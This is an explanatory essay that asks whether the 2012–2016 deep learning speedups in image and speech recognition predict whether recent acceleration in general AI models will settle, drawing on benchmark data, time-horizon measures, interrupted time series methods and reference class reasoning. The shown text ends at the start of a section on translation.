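# Are the deep learning breakthroughs of 2012–2016 a fair guide to the recent acceleration of general AI models?

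## The two periods and the question between them

Deep learning builds software from neural networks, which are large stacks of simple arithmetic units. A computer adjusts the units' settings, example by example, until the outputs are right. The idea is decades old, but between 2012 and 2016 it began to beat older methods by wide margins in image recognition, speech recognition, translation and the board game Go. Progress in each of those fields sped up and later became steadier. Since 2022 progress has sped up again, this time on many tests at once and in general-purpose systems such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. Forecasters disagree about whether the first period is any guide to the second.

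### Benchmarks, and two kinds of network

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems that researchers use to compare systems. Each problem has a known answer or some other way of scoring an attempt. The error rate is the share of problems a system gets wrong, so a score of 92% is an error rate of 8%. The two figures hold the same information, but near the top of the scale a small rise in the score can be a large proportional fall in errors. Going from 92% to 96% adds only four points to the score but halves the mistakes.

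The typical network of 2012 did one job. Its makers showed it many examples, such as photographs paired with the right labels, and adjusted it until it produced the labels itself. It could then pick a label from the same list for a new photograph. Anyone who wanted a speech recogniser had to collect recordings and train another network. Researchers could reuse techniques and hardware across fields, but mostly not the finished systems.

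A general model is a single trained model that people use for many kinds of task. The main example is the large language model, which gets most of its ability from learning to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents. The collection includes translations, computer programs, proofs and recipes, so the model learns some skill at producing each, and the user chooses the task by typing a request. Improving the model can therefore raise scores on dozens of unrelated benchmarks at once.

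### 2012–2016 and 2022–2026

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto won the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin with a deep network, later known as AlexNet. Around the same time several groups put deep networks into speech recognisers. Google began moving its translation service to a neural network in 2016, and in March of that year AlphaGo, a program from Google's subsidiary DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. Each field had its own system, which could not do the tasks of the others.

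The recent period starts with chat models. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and the stronger GPT-4 in March 2023. In September 2024 it released o1-preview and o1-mini, which Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, counts as the first reasoning models. A reasoning model works through a problem at length before it answers. Developers train it largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems, its attempts are scored, and training makes the steps behind high-scoring attempts more likely. AlphaGo had also learned partly this way, by playing against itself. The method suits mathematics and programming especially well because a computer can check the answer. "Reasoning" is a slightly loose label for what changed in 2024, since Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) lists three changes that came within a few months of each other: heavier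 reinforcement learning, more computation spent on each answer, and long written reasoning.

The next development was agents, which are models combined with software that lets them open files, run commands, look at the results and try again. This software let general models carry out jobs as well as answer questions. The jobs were at first short programming tasks, and later software and research tasks that would take a skilled person hours.

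### Measuring models that outgrow their tests

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-4 scored 92% in March 2023 on GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a September 2024 model that Epoch AI rates well below GPT-4 overall, scored 91%. On OTIS Mock AIME, a much harder set of competition problems, GPT-4 scored 1%. By August 2025, GPT-5 was scoring 91% on OTIS Mock AIME and 27% on FrontierMath, which is harder still. No single one of these tests can measure all of this progress, and Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years.

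One way round this is a composite index, which estimates a single capability score for each model from its results on many benchmarks. The composite index that matters most for the recent period is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It rests on one formula:

expected score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply scores rise with capability. The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The expected score is one half when capability equals difficulty. Once capability is far above difficulty, the score is close to 1 and hardly rises further, which is saturation. Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together; one version used 1,123 results from 147 models on 39 benchmarks. Two models with no test in common can still be placed on the same scale, as long as enough other models link their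 tests.

The index's scale has no natural unit. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150, so a difference of 20 points is roughly the gap between those two models. Epoch AI acknowledges that the single factor behind the index is hard to interpret.

The time horizon is measured in a more tangible unit, human working time. Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, and timed skilled people on most of them. The shortest take a few seconds or less. Identifying which of four files is a shell script takes three seconds, fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, writing a script to convert data between formats takes just under an hour,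 and rewriting a financial testing tool to run far faster takes eight hours. For each AI agent, they then fitted a curve that predicts its chance of success from the time the task takes a person. The time horizon is the task length at which that curve crosses 50%.

People often misread this number. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon describes how difficult a task is, not how long the agent runs. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies between tasks of the same length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. The human times used to measure difficulty come from people new to the project. When Kwa and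 colleagues tested some of METR's own programming chores, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. A 50% success rate is also low for real work, and at 80% reliability the horizons were about five times shorter.

Equal multiples of an AI system's time horizon are not equally hard to achieve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

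Time horizons also saturate once models can complete the longest tasks in the set. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

Pretraining loss measures a language model's progress without exam questions. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of making the model, in which it learns to predict text. The loss measures how badly the model, before any later training, predicts text or code it has not seen. At each step the model gives a probability to every possible next piece of text. The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the piece that actually came next. Lower is better, and the loss would be 0.69 if p were always one half and 1.39 if p were always one quarter. Some researchers call the same quantity log-perplexity. Loss can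 reveal small improvements that no exam would detect, but nobody can tell from it what a model can do.

Training compute is the amount of computation used to train a released model, counted in arithmetic operations. Epoch AI estimates that the largest version of GPT-2, from 2019, took about 2 × 10²¹ operations and GPT-4 about 2 × 10²⁵, a ten-thousandfold increase in under four years. Experiment compute is the computation researchers use to test ideas, most of which never reach a product.

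### What is in dispute

A speedup is any period in which a measure improves faster than its earlier trend. Suppose a score has been rising by 6 points a year and then gains 14 in a single year. That year alone isn't enough to tell which of three patterns the score is following. The gain could be a jump, after which the score goes back to rising 6 points a year. It could be the start of a faster steady trend of 14 points a year. Or it could be the start of compounding acceleration, in which the yearly gain keeps growing, for example from 14 to 20 to 30. The first two patterns settle, meaning that the yearly gain becomes constant again, at its old value or a new one. A score that stops rising because it has reached the test's maximum is a separate matter.

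According to Epoch AI, the best ECI score has risen by 6 points a year among non-reasoning models and by 14 points a year among reasoning models since September 2024. If the rate returned from 14 to 6, the best score after three years would be 24 points lower than if it had stayed at 14, a larger gap than the one between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

Forecasts of when AI will automate AI research depend heavily on which of these continuations is real. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive, roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human team without AI. The most bullish of them had previously given even odds of this happening before 2029. In November 2026, all of them forecast it for some time in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown.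 They revised their forecasts because METR estimated that progress at the AI developer Anthropic was running at about twice its historical rate, mostly due to AI.

That is a large change of view to base on one number. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the old rate, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Still, the forecast does depend heavily on that number. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, simple extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. She also argues that even holding the faster pace is demanding, because each improvement makes the next one harder to find. Unless computing power grows faster too, AI's help to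 researchers has to keep growing just to maintain that pace.

The recent data don't settle the question. Epoch AI compared eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity on a finite date. On the three measures that had sped up, two straight lines (one for reasoning models, one for the rest) did best, but several curves that keep bending upward also did well. Curves that flatten out are also hard to judge. METR sees no sign of slowing in the time horizon, but it warns that the early part of an S-shaped curve looks like exponential growth, so tiny differences in the data lead to very different estimates of the ceiling.

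One view is that deep learning has produced speedups before, that they settled, and that this one probably will too. This view treats the events of 2012–2016 as a reference class, a set of past cases from which to forecast a new one. This approach requires no theory of how AI progress works, and it guards against assuming that a steep trend will continue. It is also plausible that progress would slow because some of the gains from a new method can happen only once. For example, a developer can raise reinforcement learning from a small share of its training budget to a large one, but it can't repeat that increase once the share is large.

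The opposing view is that the earlier cases were too narrow, cheap and isolated to be a guide. Each concerned one task. Krizhevsky and his colleagues trained AlexNet on two consumer graphics cards, whereas training a leading general model today is a major industrial investment. A better image classifier also did very little to help anyone invent the next one, while today's models write code and run experiments for the people building their successors. This speeding up of AI research by AI systems is called AI feedback, and if it is strong enough, it could keep a speedup going past the point where earlier ones settled.

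A difference of this kind counts as a disanalogy only if it changes what the past cases predict. Larger budgets, for example, might carry the current speedup further, or they might mean that developers reach the limit of what they can spend sooner. Spending on computation also rose in the earlier period, and the speedups of those years still settled. Kwa and colleagues cite an estimate by Amodei and Hernandez that the computation used in AI training doubled about every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018.

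## The argument from past speedups, premise by premise

Anyone who expects the recent speedup to settle because the earlier ones did relies on two premises and a conclusion:

1. The deep learning speedups of 2012–2016 settled.
2. The recent speedup resembles them in whatever made them settle.
3. So the recent speedup will probably settle too.

The claim about the past is false if progress in image recognition, speech recognition, translation and game playing kept getting faster after the first burst. A single exception would weaken the argument but not refute it, because its conclusion is only about what is probable. Less obviously, the claim also fails if scores flattened only because the benchmarks were saturated.

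The claim that the recent speedup resembles the early ones is harder to check because it depends on why the early ones settled. Each field may have moved from an old method to a new one, with the gains ending when the move was complete. In that case, the resemblance would break down if today's developers kept getting new methods, for instance because AI systems were inventing them. The early speedups could also have settled because budgets stopped growing, in which case the question is how long budgets can keep growing now.

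If the rate of progress kept rising year after year, on a scale chosen beforehand, that would refute the conclusion directly. The conclusion also might not follow even if both premises are true, because general models might face everything that slowed image recognition but also have something speeding them up that image recognition lacked.

The conclusion also needs a date. Nothing physical accelerates forever, so the prediction that the acceleration will eventually settle is almost certainly true, but it is of little use in the dispute over automated AI research, which is about the next few years. If the acceleration compounded until 2030 and then settled, the people who expected it to compound would have been right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) lists a textbook guideline that an analogy becomes more plausible as its conclusion becomes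 weaker. A forecaster can therefore make the argument from precedent look strong just by leaving out the date.

### What counts as settling

Let y be some measure of performance and t the time in years. Before the speedup, y follows a straight line:

y = a + bt

Here a is the starting level and b is the yearly gain. From the start of the speedup, at time t0, two terms join the formula:

y = a + bt + d + c(t − t0)

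The term d is the size of a jump, and c is an extra yearly gain, so the new rate of progress is b + c.

Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate the effects of new policies. In *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016) apply it to Italy's ban on smoking in public places, which began on 10 January 2005. They used 59 months of hospital admissions for acute coronary events, such as heart attacks, and assumed that the ban would change the level of admissions but not the slope. They found that admissions were 11% lower after the ban.

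Counting the extra slope from t0 is easy to get wrong. The three researchers first printed the formula with c multiplied by t, and corrected it in a 2020 corrigendum. If the break comes in year 3, c is 8 points a year and there is no jump, the faulty version still adds 24 points at the break, so the estimate of d has to be −24 to cancel them.

In these terms, a jump has d above zero and c equal to zero, while a faster steady trend has a constant c above zero. In compounding acceleration, the slope is still rising, so no single value of c fits. A speedup has settled once the slope is constant again, even if the new slope is lower than b.

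The table uses invented numbers for a score that had been rising by 6 points a year and had reached 100 when the speedup began.

| Shape | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old trend, no speedup | 106 | 112 | 118 |
| Jump of 8 points | 114 | 120 | 126 |
| Faster steady trend (14 a year) | 114 | 128 | 142 |
| Compounding (14, then 20, then 30) | 114 | 134 | 164 |
| Jump spread over two years | 114 | 128 | 134 |

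All four speedups look alike after a year. The one in the bottom row matches the faster steady trend exactly for two years, and it can be recognized as a jump only in the third year, when the gain drops back to 6. Lopez Bernal and colleagues include this shape among their examples, as a temporary change of slope that leaves only a change of level. If a new training method takes two years to spread through an industry, its effect could easily have this shape.

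An analyst needs a minimum amount of data to tell the shapes apart. *The performance of interrupted time series designs*, a paper on learning losses during the COVID-19 school closures, sets the minimum at two measurements on each side of the break, because a single point has no slope. To detect compounding, an analyst must see the slope rise after the break. That requires comparing at least two successive gains, which takes three measurements, or many more if the scores are noisy.

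Lopez Bernal and colleagues advise researchers to choose the shape beforehand, from what they know about the mechanism, because trying every shape and keeping the best fit makes random fluctuations more likely to pass for real effects. The Italian analysis used an immediate change of level because earlier evidence suggested that the acute risks of passive smoking disappear soon after exposure ends. For AI, the equivalent would be a theory of what the new methods do. A one-time improvement to every model suggests a jump. A lasting increase in the number of good researchers suggests a faster steady trend, at least if ideas don't get harder to find. AI feedback suggests compounding, although weak feedback might only keep the pace steady, for the reason Cotra gives.

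The smoking ban also had a date, and the AI speedup doesn't really have one. September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out, is a natural choice for t0, but developers changed several things around then. One change might have caused a jump that is already over, while the effect of another might still be growing.

The claim that a speedup will settle is weaker than it sounds, because progress need not return to its old rate. If the yearly gain rises from 6 points to 12 and stays there, the speedup has settled, and progress is twice as fast as before for as long as the trend lasts. The difference becomes very large for anything that researchers plot on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal multiples. For example, a time horizon that doubles every eight months grows about 23-fold in three years. If the doubling time falls to four months and stays there, the horizon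 grows 512-fold over the same period. On the logarithmic scale, that growth is a straight line with twice the old slope, so the speedup has settled by the definition above.

Whether a series has settled at all can also depend on the choice of scale. Suppose an image recogniser's error rate falls from 32% to 16%, 8%, 4% and 2% in successive years. The rate halves every year, so progress is steady on a logarithmic scale. In percentage points, the yearly cuts are 16, 8, 4 and 2, so progress appears to slow. If the error rate instead falls from 26% to 20%, 14%, 8% and 2%, progress is steady at six percentage points a year. But as a share of the previous year's rate, the cuts are 23%, 30%, 43% and 75%, so progress appears to accelerate.

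Neither raw error nor log error is the true scale, and whether any measure of capability has equal intervals is an open question. A forecaster who argues from precedent therefore has to judge the old cases and the new one on the same kind of scale. Showing that image recognition levelled off in raw error while general models are improving rapidly in log error would be an unfair comparison, though perhaps an unintentional one.

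### Choosing the cases to compare

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman learned to take past cases seriously from a project of his own. In the 1970s he assembled a team to write a school textbook on judgment and decision making. After about a year, he asked everyone to write down how long the rest would take, and their estimates ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked the team's curriculum expert, Seymour Fox, how similar teams had fared. Fox said that about 40% had never finished, and that he couldn't think of any that had finished in less than seven years. He also rated their own team slightly below average, although his written estimate had been as optimistic as everyone else's. The team took another eight years to finish the book.

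In *Beware the 'inside view'*, Kahneman calls the accuracy of the forecast in that one case a fluke and rests his argument on general grounds. He argues that a forecaster should start with what usually happens in similar cases, then adjust for what is special about this one. The procedure works, he says, "if the reference class is properly chosen".

Forecasts can take what is usually called the inside view, which works from the details of the case, or the outside view, which works from the record of similar cases. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, argue that decision makers have a strong tendency to treat their problems as unique and neglect the statistics of the past. An earlier report, *Intuitive Prediction* by Kahneman and Tversky (1977), describes how detailed knowledge of a case and intense involvement in it can worsen this tendency by hiding the relevance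 of other cases. That description fits people who build AI systems. They know a great deal about what is new in their models, and an outsider might reasonably wonder whether researchers in 2014 also thought their situation was unique.

Kahneman and Tversky also saw that someone has to choose the class, and that the choice is a compromise. A publisher predicting a new novel's sales could look at hardcover novels in general, books on the same topic, or the author's earlier books. There are enough hardcover novels to give a reliable spread of sales, but most have little in common with the new book. The author's earlier books are the natural comparison, but there may be only three, and the new one could easily sell better or worse than all of them.

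One of their suggestions helps the argument from precedent. Development projects in different technologies are hard to compare by cost, because each has its own needs, but easier to compare by the percentage by which they overran their budgets. Changing the quantity to be predicted in this way can turn unlike cases into a usable class. The error rate of a speech recogniser, the playing strength of a Go program and the ECI score of a language model are not sensibly comparable, but asking whether each one's rate of progress became constant again at least gives answers of the same kind.

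The reference class problem arises because an event fits many descriptions and its probability can change with the description. Philosophers have usually treated this as a defect of the view that a probability is a frequency, since a frequency depends on which cases one counts. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, the philosopher Alan Hájek argues that versions of it also arise for the rival views that a probability is a ratio of equally possible outcomes, a degree of support from evidence, a physical tendency or a person's degree of belief. So a forecaster cannot avoid the problem by saying that a number merely expresses personal confidence. The same person may be confident that "a deep learning speedup" will settle and doubtful that "a speedup in which the technology helps to improve itself" will, though both phrases may describe the same event.

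The recent speedup could plausibly belong to several classes. One is the fields that deep learning transformed between 2012 and 2016. Another is sudden gains in technology generally, a much broader set that the research group AI Impacts has surveyed. Or deep learning could be a single case that began in 2012 and has not finished, with image recognition and language models as episodes within it. The argument from precedent would then have no precedents to use, because there would be no completed cases.

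Reference class forecasting has worked best where the reference class is large. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to project management*, describes how the American Planning Association endorsed it in 2005, after a study of demand forecasts for public works. Collins reports in *The outside view* that planners typically overestimate demand for rail projects by 51%, and they can use a database of major projects to correct their estimates. Planners used this method for Edinburgh's tram and London's Crossrail. No such database exists for AI speedups. The earlier period has perhaps five well-known ones, and the people who made them used much the same methods and hardware.

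Making only one forecast also makes it harder to choose a reference class. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) argues that the problem eases for someone who makes predictions about many individuals at once. An insurer with a million customers, for example, can test whether its probabilities match outcomes across many overlapping groups. Someone forecasting the recent speedup has only one case and can't determine from statistics alone which group it belongs to.

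The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo wants people to stop using the term "the outside view". In *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), an essay published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, he lists methods he has heard people call by that name, including extending a trend, deferring to experts or markets, adjusting by intuition for a suspected bias, and distrusting a claim because it sounds like science fiction. He roughly estimates that only a fifth of uses involve a reference class, and the shared name gives the other methods a good reputation they haven't earned. He doesn't object to reference classes, and he thinks every method on his list has its uses, but he wants people to say which one they are using.

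His advice matters here because two methods on the list lead to different conclusions, though people using either one could claim to be taking the outside view. Someone who looks at past speedups concludes that this one will settle, while someone who simply extends the latest acceleration gets Cotra's result of superintelligence within a year.

Kokotajlo also separates reference class forecasting from analogy, which he describes as similar "but with lower standards", since the sample can be small and the likeness loose. By that distinction, the argument from the 2012–2016 speedups is an analogy. It may still have some value, but with so few cases, its strength depends mostly on how closely those speedups resemble the recent one.

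### Which differences matter

Counting similarities and differences is a poor way to judge an analogy, because both can be irrelevant to the conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. "Has the same colour as", said of swans, works logically just like "is the same length as", said of line segments. Swans of the same colour tend to gather in groups, but it would be absurd to infer that line segments of the same length do too.

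Two tests proposed by the philosopher Mary Hesse are more relevant. The known similarities should be causally connected to the feature being inferred, and the two cases should not differ in anything essential to that connection. Physicists once modelled heat as a fluid, with great success. Conservation of the fluid was central to the model, so on Hesse's account the analogy became unacceptable once they found that heat is not conserved. Her critics reply that no difference is essential for every analogy. Boxes differ fundamentally from rectangles because they have another dimension. Yet a square has the largest area of all rectangles with a given perimeter, and this is a good reason to guess that a cube has the largest volume of all boxes with a given surface area.

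Paul Bartha's answer, in the same literature, is to start with the connection within the familiar case. For rectangles, that connection is the proof that the square is best. Bartha then asks which features the proof uses and whether any of them is known to be missing in three dimensions. A missing feature that the proof relied on is a critical disanalogy, while other differences don't matter, however large they are.

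For AI, this means that a difference between the two periods matters only if it bears on why the early speedups settled. Image classifiers worked on pixels and language models work on text, but as far as anyone knows, this large difference is irrelevant. A new source of research labour would matter if the early speedups settled because researchers ran short of good ideas, but it would matter much less if they settled because money ran short, unless the new labour also saved money.

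The criterion also applies to similarities, and a similarity can count against an argument. For example, one might argue that simple life could exist on Mars because microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes. Mars is colder now than it was 3.5 billion years ago, which makes it more like Antarctica. But cold is bad for life, so this similarity weakens the case. In AI, training computation has grown fast in both periods. That growth drives progress, so the similarity alone is no reason to expect progress to settle. Evidence that the growth ran into a limit in the earlier period and is approaching one again would help the argument.

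All of this assumes that someone knows why the early speedups settled. If no one does, the argument still has some force. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the electricity in his laboratory, and predicted that they would share a thirteenth, attraction to pointed metal. He had no causal explanation linking the twelve properties to the thirteenth. His prediction was reasonable, but he treated it as a reason to run the experiment. A forecaster who knows only that several speedups settled is in a similar position, but has a far shorter list to reason from.

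### An illustrative calculation

A small calculation shows how the answer depends on these choices. Its numbers are made up to illustrate the reasoning and are not a forecast. Suppose five earlier speedups all settled within a few years, and we want to know whether the recent one will too.

The eighteenth-century mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace had a formula for problems of this kind, the rule of succession. If something has happened s times in n trials, the probability that it happens next time is

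(s + 1) / (n + 2)

Five successes out of five give 6/7, or 86%. The added numbers represent one imaginary earlier success and one imaginary earlier failure, which keep a short run of successes from producing certainty.

The five cases may share a cause. Researchers in several fields adopted the same kind of network, trained on the same kind of chip, within a few years of each other, so what happened later in each field was not independent of the others. If the five cases provide only as much information as two independent ones, the formula gives 3/4.

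Finally, suppose new evidence is three times more likely if the recent speedup does not settle than if it does. A 3/4 probability that the speedup settles is the same as odds of 3 to 1. The evidence divides those odds by three, leaving odds of 1 to 1, or a probability of 1/2.

| Independent cases | Probability of settling | After the new evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6/7 (86%) | 2/3 (67%) |
| 2 | 3/4 (75%) | 1/2 (50%) |
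| 1 | 2/3 (67%) | 2/5 (40%) |
| 0 | 1/2 (50%) | 1/4 (25%) |

The bottom row is for someone who regards deep learning since 2012 as one unfinished case.

Every step is open to dispute, beginning with the formula. It assumes that we know only that both outcomes are possible, and that every underlying rate of settling is equally likely before we see any cases. Other starting assumptions are equally reasonable. A common alternative adds half a success and half a failure instead of one of each, which gives 92% for five out of five. The larger problem is that the formula ignores what we know about causes, as Laplace himself recognized. He used it to calculate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow, then remarked that the figure would be far higher for anyone who understood what makes it rise. For AI too, a good account of why speedups settle would be more useful than the count, and it could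 raise or lower the estimate.

Cutting five cases to two is a matter of judgment, since no standard method gives that number here. It also assumes that the recent speedup has its own cause. If the recent speedup has the same cause as the earlier ones, then five fields that all settled for one reason are very good evidence that this field will too. Whether to discount the cases at all therefore depends on whether the recent speedup resembles the earlier ones, which the calculation was supposed to help determine.

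The list of cases is also suspect. People remember the speedups of 2012–2016 because they were striking, and can call them settled because enough time has passed. A list of settled cases excludes speedups still under way, so it will miss those that settle slowly, if any exist.

An opposite bias favours expecting progress to settle. Kahneman and Tversky point out that firms with an exceptional year tend to do somewhat worse the next, because part of an exceptional result is luck. Forecasters are asking about general models because recent progress looks exceptional, so some slowdown from the best-looking stretch would be no surprise even if nothing about the technology had changed. The noisier the measures, the more weight this deserves. It matters a lot for one startling estimate and much less for a trend that has held across dozens of models.

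The factor of three is the least certain number in the example. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress was running at about twice its historical rate is evidence against settling only to the extent that it indicates the rate is still rising, or that AI's own contribution will keep it rising. A rate that doubles and then holds steady counts as settled. Epoch AI's comparison of curves is little help, since straight lines and upward-bending curves both fitted well. For evidence like that, the factor is close to one, and the probability in the example stays near 3/4. A factor of ten would lower it to 23%.

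It is also easy to count a single difference twice against the argument from precedent, because each step looks sensible by itself. Someone might reduce five cases to two, arguing that AI feedback makes the recent speedup a different sort of thing, and then cite AI feedback again as the new evidence.

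## What followed the speedups of 2012–2016

The old records mostly support the claim that the deep learning speedups of 2012–2016 settled. In all five of the best-known cases, progress slowed after its fastest stretch. But in some fields it remained faster than before deep learning. In others, the test had little room left for improvement by then, so the later rate is hard to judge.

### Image recognition

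The ImageNet contest ran every year from 2010 to 2017. In its main task, programs labelled photographs using a list of 1,000 categories. A program had five guesses for each photograph and made an error if all five were wrong. The organisers published the winning error rates for the first five contests in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). They also published winning error rates in slides that Park, Liu and colleagues (2017) prepared for the last contest.

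| Year | Winning error | Fall in percentage points | Share of the previous year's errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | | |
| 2011 | 25.8% | 2.4 | 9% |
| 2012 (AlexNet) | 16.4% | 9.4 | 36% |
| 2013 | 11.7% | 4.7 | 29% |
| 2014 | 6.66% | 5.0 | 43% |
| 2015 | 3.57% | 3.1 | 46% |
| 2016 | 2.99% | 0.6 | 16% |
| 2017 | 2.25% | 0.7 | 25% |

The trend before AlexNet rests on only two contests, and the organisers changed some of the categories in both 2011 and 2012, so it is a weak baseline. Measured against it, AlexNet made almost four years of progress in one. The 2012 runner-up had an error rate of 26.2%, slightly worse than the 2011 winner's, so without AlexNet the contest would have shown no progress that year.

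Progress remained faster after 2012 than it had been before. In each of the next three years, the winner removed about 40% of the remaining errors, slightly more than AlexNet had. Some of this progress came from other teams adopting deep networks. In 2013 the contest drew 24 teams, more than in the previous three years combined, and the vast majority used them. Entries grew from 29 in 2012 to 172 in 2016.

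Progress in image recognition then slowed. The gains of 2016 and 2017 were well below the 2.4 percentage points gained in 2011, before deep learning. But they cut the remaining errors by an average of about 21% a year, more than twice the earlier rate. Two contests are too few to establish a new trend on either measure.

Progress may have slowed because there was little room left for improvement. A trained human annotator misclassified 5.1% of a sample of 1,500 test images. In February 2015, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* reported a network with an error rate of 4.94%, but warned that this did not make machine vision better than human vision in general. The organisers retired the classification task after 2017, by which time it had essentially served its purpose, according to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

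But the contest had other tasks with more room for improvement, and progress on those slowed at the same time. In detection, a program must find and outline every object from 200 categories. It is scored from 0 to 100, with penalties for missed objects and false alarms. The slides by Park and colleagues show the best score rising from 23 in 2013 to 44 in 2014 and 62 in 2015, then only to 66 and 73 in the next two years. In a third task, locating the main object, the error rate fell from 25% to 9% in 2015, then to 7.7% and 6.2%. Detection still had 38 points left to gain when progress slowed, so a lack of room for improvement can't be the whole explanation.

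### Speech recognition

The standard measure of a speech recogniser is its word error rate, the number of words it inserts, drops or gets wrong, divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. The best-known test is Switchboard, a set of telephone conversations between strangers given a topic to discuss. Researchers usually report results on it together with results on CallHome, a harder set of calls between friends and relatives.

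*The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (Saon, Kuo and colleagues, 2015) lists the milestones before deep learning. The best systems had error rates of 43% in 1995, 19.3% in 2000 and 15.2% in 2004, though not all on the same recordings. Error rates therefore fell by about 15% a year from 1995 to 2000 and about 6% a year from 2000 to 2004.

The first large result from deep networks came from Microsoft. In *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*, Seide, Li and Yu (2011) cut the error rate on a related set of phone calls from 27.4% to 18.5%. With errors falling 6% a year, this cut of about a third would have taken more than six years. But they started from a fairly simple recogniser, and the gain over the most elaborate older systems was smaller. By 2015, according to Saon and colleagues, several groups were reaching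 12–14% on Switchboard with much simpler systems than the one that had scored 15.2%.

The records then fell quickly for about two years and slowly after that.

| Date | Developer | Switchboard error | CallHome error |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2015 | IBM | 8.0% | 14.1% |
| October 2016 | Microsoft | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| August 2017 | Microsoft | 5.1% | |
| January 2020 | IBM | 4.7% | 7.8% |
| May 2021 | IBM | 4.3% | 6.8% |

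Microsoft announced in 2016 that its system had reached human parity in transcribing conversations. To measure human accuracy, Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016), in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, added the test recordings to the weekly workload of a commercial transcription service without telling the transcribers. These professionals made errors on 5.9% of the words in Switchboard and 11.3% in CallHome, slightly more than the system did.

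IBM disputed the human figures. *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017) used transcribers who had good records and knew about the experiment. Three worked independently, a fourth checked their work, and IBM reported the lowest error rates, 5.1% on Switchboard and 6.8% on CallHome. IBM's own new system scored 5.5% on Switchboard, so by this standard it had not reached parity, and the paper called parity on CallHome "a distant dream". Five months later, *The Microsoft 2017 Conversational Speech Recognition System* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2017) described a system that matched the 5.1%. *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* (Stolcke and Droppo, 2017) points out that people would do better still if there were more transcribers or if they could confer. A claim of parity therefore depends on how much effort goes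 into the human transcripts. *Speech Recognition Is Not Solved* (2017) objected that recognisers still worked only for some people, most of the time.

IBM's 2015 forecast shows how hard it was to judge the pace of progress during the speedup. Saon and colleagues expected machines to reach human accuracy on Switchboard "within the next decade", probably with several orders of magnitude more training data. Microsoft claimed parity 17 months later, with about the same 2,000 hours of recorded speech. But IBM's target was a human error rate of 4%, a widely repeated figure that Microsoft's researchers traced to a "personal communication". The record in 2021 was 4.3%, still slightly above that target, so the forecast looks reasonable by IBM's standard.

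From May 2015 to October 2016, Switchboard errors fell by about 20% a year. From then until May 2021, they fell by about 6% a year, the same as in 2000–2004. Taken alone, this looks like a jump spread over several years, followed by a return to the old rate.

However, the test had little room left to measure progress. *On the limit of English conversational speech recognition* (Tüske, Saon and Kingsbury, 2021) described its own record result as practically reaching the limit of the benchmark. *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark* (Faria, Janin and colleagues, 2022) then corrected the reference transcripts and changed some scoring rules. The same system's error rate dropped from 4.3% to 2.3%, so nearly half of its apparent errors came from the test.

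CallHome is a better guide to the underlying pace because systems had more room to improve on it. Its errors fell by 16% a year up to October 2016 and by 10% a year afterwards, a much milder slowdown. The 2021 system's 6.8% matched the human figure that IBM had considered distant four years earlier. A crude correction to Switchboard gives a similar result. If flaws in the test account for two percentage points of every score, the yearly fall in errors went from about 28% to about 10%. The correction is crude because the rescoring helped weaker systems more. Progress in speech recognition probably slowed after 2016, but by less than the uncorrected Switchboard figures suggest.

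### Translation

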